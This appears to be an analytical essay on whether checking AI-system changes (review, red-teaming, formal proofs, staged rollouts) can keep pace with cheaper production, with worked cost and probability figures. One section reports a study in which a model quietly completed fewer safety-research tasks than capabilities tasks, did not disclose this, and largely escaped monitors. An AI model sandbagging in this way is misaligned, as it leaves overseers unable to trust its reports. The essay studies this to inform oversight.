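Suppose a laboratory has B dollars a month, and each change costs a dollars to make and h dollars to check. It can make and check B/(a + h) changes a month. If it has $12 million, and each change costs $2 million to make and $1 million to check, it can make and check four. If the cost of making a change falls to $200,000, it can make and check 10, and even if making changes were free, the limit would be 12. But if it stopped checking, it could make 60 changes at $200,000 each. Cheaper production therefore lets the laboratory check more changes, but it raises the gain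 from skipping checks by much more.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of other researchers' results, finds a similar bottleneck in software. In one of the studies it reviews, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. At Google, the author of an average change spends about 60 minutes guiding it through review. At that rate, five changes a week take an engineer five hours, and 40 would take the whole working week.

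The throughput condition also applies to science, where researchers must check AI-written papers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, observes that writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to screen out many bad ones. A field can filter its papers only while the work of checking each one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what its members can manage.

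### Whether changes really get cheaper

The cost of changing prompts, tools and ordinary code has fallen a lot. The cost of making a new base model has fallen less, because an AI system that writes the training code doesn't replace the chips that run it. Cotra estimates that AI might have to multiply researchers' labor about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A tenfold increase in labor therefore needn't produce ten times as many models to certify.

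The GitHub figures are consistent with this. Releases rose by 30% while commits rose by 180%, so commits per release more than doubled. Some of the extra code may never reach users, and reviewers may be holding some of it back. The figures don't show that developers released more unchecked work, although Bhati also cites a Google survey in which organizations that used more AI had less stable software.

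Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, partly because paper mills and careless authors can flood a journal whatever tools its editors have. This comparison with science is weaker for an AI laboratory, which employs the people who submit changes and can limit how many they submit. Ma's remedy may still help. Authors would record each claim, its evidence and its assumptions as separate linked parts, so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct the argument from prose. If this takes an author 10 hours and saves each reviewer two, five reviewers are enough to recover the time. A certificate in this form would also make it easier to see which evidence a later change affects.

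### Whether checking still needs scarce people

Verifying some kinds of work already takes less labor than it used to. AI has written proofs that would have taken experts years, and a small program can check them. Automated attackers find jailbreaks, and other models grade the target model's answers.

Results are best where something other than a language model determines whether the work is good. Bhati describes a system at Meta in which a language model writes software tests and ordinary programs filter them. In an evaluation on Instagram, 75% of the test cases compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that earlier tests had missed. Across wider trials, engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations. Extra tests may add little without a filter. In another study Bhati cites, prompting coding agents to write more tests didn't significantly change how often they solved the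 problem.

People are still hard to replace in deciding what counts as success, such as which answers to a biology question give dangerous help. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating routine work could leave too few people able to supervise the machines later, because experts learn by doing that work. For AI evaluation this is still a prediction, but the field has only a few hundred full-time outside specialists, so it has few to spare.

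### Whether competition rewards unchecked release

The testing windows that shrank from months to days suggest that competition puts pressure on checks. The pauses of 2026 and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence to the contrary. But those decisions mostly followed incidents, so they show that companies will slow down after a visible failure, not that they will always do so before one.

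*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that deploying unverified work can be profitable, but also that reliable verification will become one of a company's strongest advantages over its rivals. Both can be true, for different defects. Customers who buy an assistant that writes faulty code will notice and may leave, so the company gains from checking for those faults. They are much less likely to notice that the assistant would help a stranger make a weapon. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the failures that would hurt outsiders most, and Catalini and colleagues propose legal liability to make companies pay for those failures.

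### When finding outruns fixing

The usual reply to this argument is that AI speeds up checking as well. If the costs of making and checking changes fell at the same rate, checking would stay the same share of the budget. But faster checking doesn't necessarily mean faults get fixed faster.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws with a fix and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. A laboratory can assign more engineers to repair its own system, but it can still find faults faster than they can fix them.

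Repairs also make the queue longer, because each one is a new change that needs a check. The single team receives a change every three weeks and takes six weeks on average to clear it. If a quarter of its checks find a fault, and each repaired version takes as long to check as the first, the team's load rises from 67% to 89%. The average change then takes 24 weeks to clear, even if the repairs themselves take no time. If a third of the checks found a fault, the team would never catch up. Better testers find more faults, so they can cause the team to fail the throughput condition unless a repair needs a shorter check than the original change.

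### When AI checks AI

Using one model to check another saves labor, but the two may miss the same defects, and Catalini and colleagues call the resulting confidence false. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. Now suppose every model of that kind misses the same 10% of defects, and the remaining misses are independent. Each checker still misses 20% on its own, but together they miss about 11%, and adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring this below 10%.

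The checks therefore need to fail in different ways. For a risky software change, Bhati suggests combining automatic code analysis, tests by people and machines, security checks, review by the people responsible for that code, and a small trial release. A proof checker is especially useful in this mix because it applies fixed rules, and there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors as a language model. But it can't correct a specification that leaves something out.

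A model may also do worse work when asked to help with safety. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. Astra didn't say that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

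At those rates, the same model gives developers about 1.6 times as much help with making changes as with this kind of checking. The larger danger is that the laboratory doesn't know this is happening, because if a model stops an attack search early without reporting it, the record looks the same as when there was nothing to find. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so the result doesn't show that AI is unreliable for every check. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, were ones it could reasonably have refused outright. Red-teaming often involves similar tasks, so it is probably more vulnerable to this problem than running a fixed set of tests. A laboratory could plant known defects to find out whether an AI tester was holding back, just as it might to measure its human testers.

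### Letting the checks set the pace

A laboratory that can't check changes faster can slow the stream of changes instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal to do this with common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The next model would have to wait for the checks, so no backlog of more capable models could build up, though the laboratory would still bear the cost of the delay.

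Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in response and supports work on shared measures. Kaplan also warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. For example, loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on loss alone might never have stopped the company while its models learned to reason and to work as agents. Loss also depends on the training data and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so the same number can mean different things at two companies. A limit would work better if it combined loss with tests of the finished model, though this would require more checking.

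### How the three methods compare

The interval between releases affects each method differently. An old proof may pass within minutes when rerun, and even repairing the garbage collector's proof took less than two weeks, after long preparation. Either would fit into a 25-day interval.

A shorter interval weakens red-teaming more. If testers need 60 days on average to find a hidden capability, they have a 60% chance of finding it within 55 days, but only a 34% chance within 25. Having a second team test the next model doesn't improve those odds, though testers may learn from one model where to look in another.

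In a staged rollout, the interval between changes limits how rare a failure the laboratory can notice. Suppose the first stage gets 1% of the traffic for the assistant with 10 million uses a day, and users report 5% of failures. In 55 days, the laboratory has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report of any failure that occurs more often than about once in 92,000 uses. In 25 days, that threshold is about once in 42,000 uses.

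| Method | Cost per change | Latency | What the next change can reuse | When it keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A little compute if the old proof passes; agent time and expert supervision, or a person-year by hand, if an invariant breaks | Minutes to weeks with AI; up to years by hand | Most of the proof, if the invariants still hold | The claim is exact, it concerns the software around the model, and most edits leave the invariants alone |
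| Red-teaming and outside evaluation | About $100,000 to repeat an existing set of tests, in the earlier illustration; $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited outside audit | A day for automatic tests; weeks or months for a deep search | Tasks, graders and known attacks, but not the search for new ones | Automatic tests cover every change, and only a few changes need a search that takes longer than the gap between releases |
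| Staged rollout | Monitoring, at perhaps 20% of the compute it watches, plus false alarms and harm to the first users | Hours for common failures; months for rare ones | Monitors and old conversations, but little evidence about the new model's behavior | Failures are frequent, visible and reversible, and each stage lasts long enough for them to appear |
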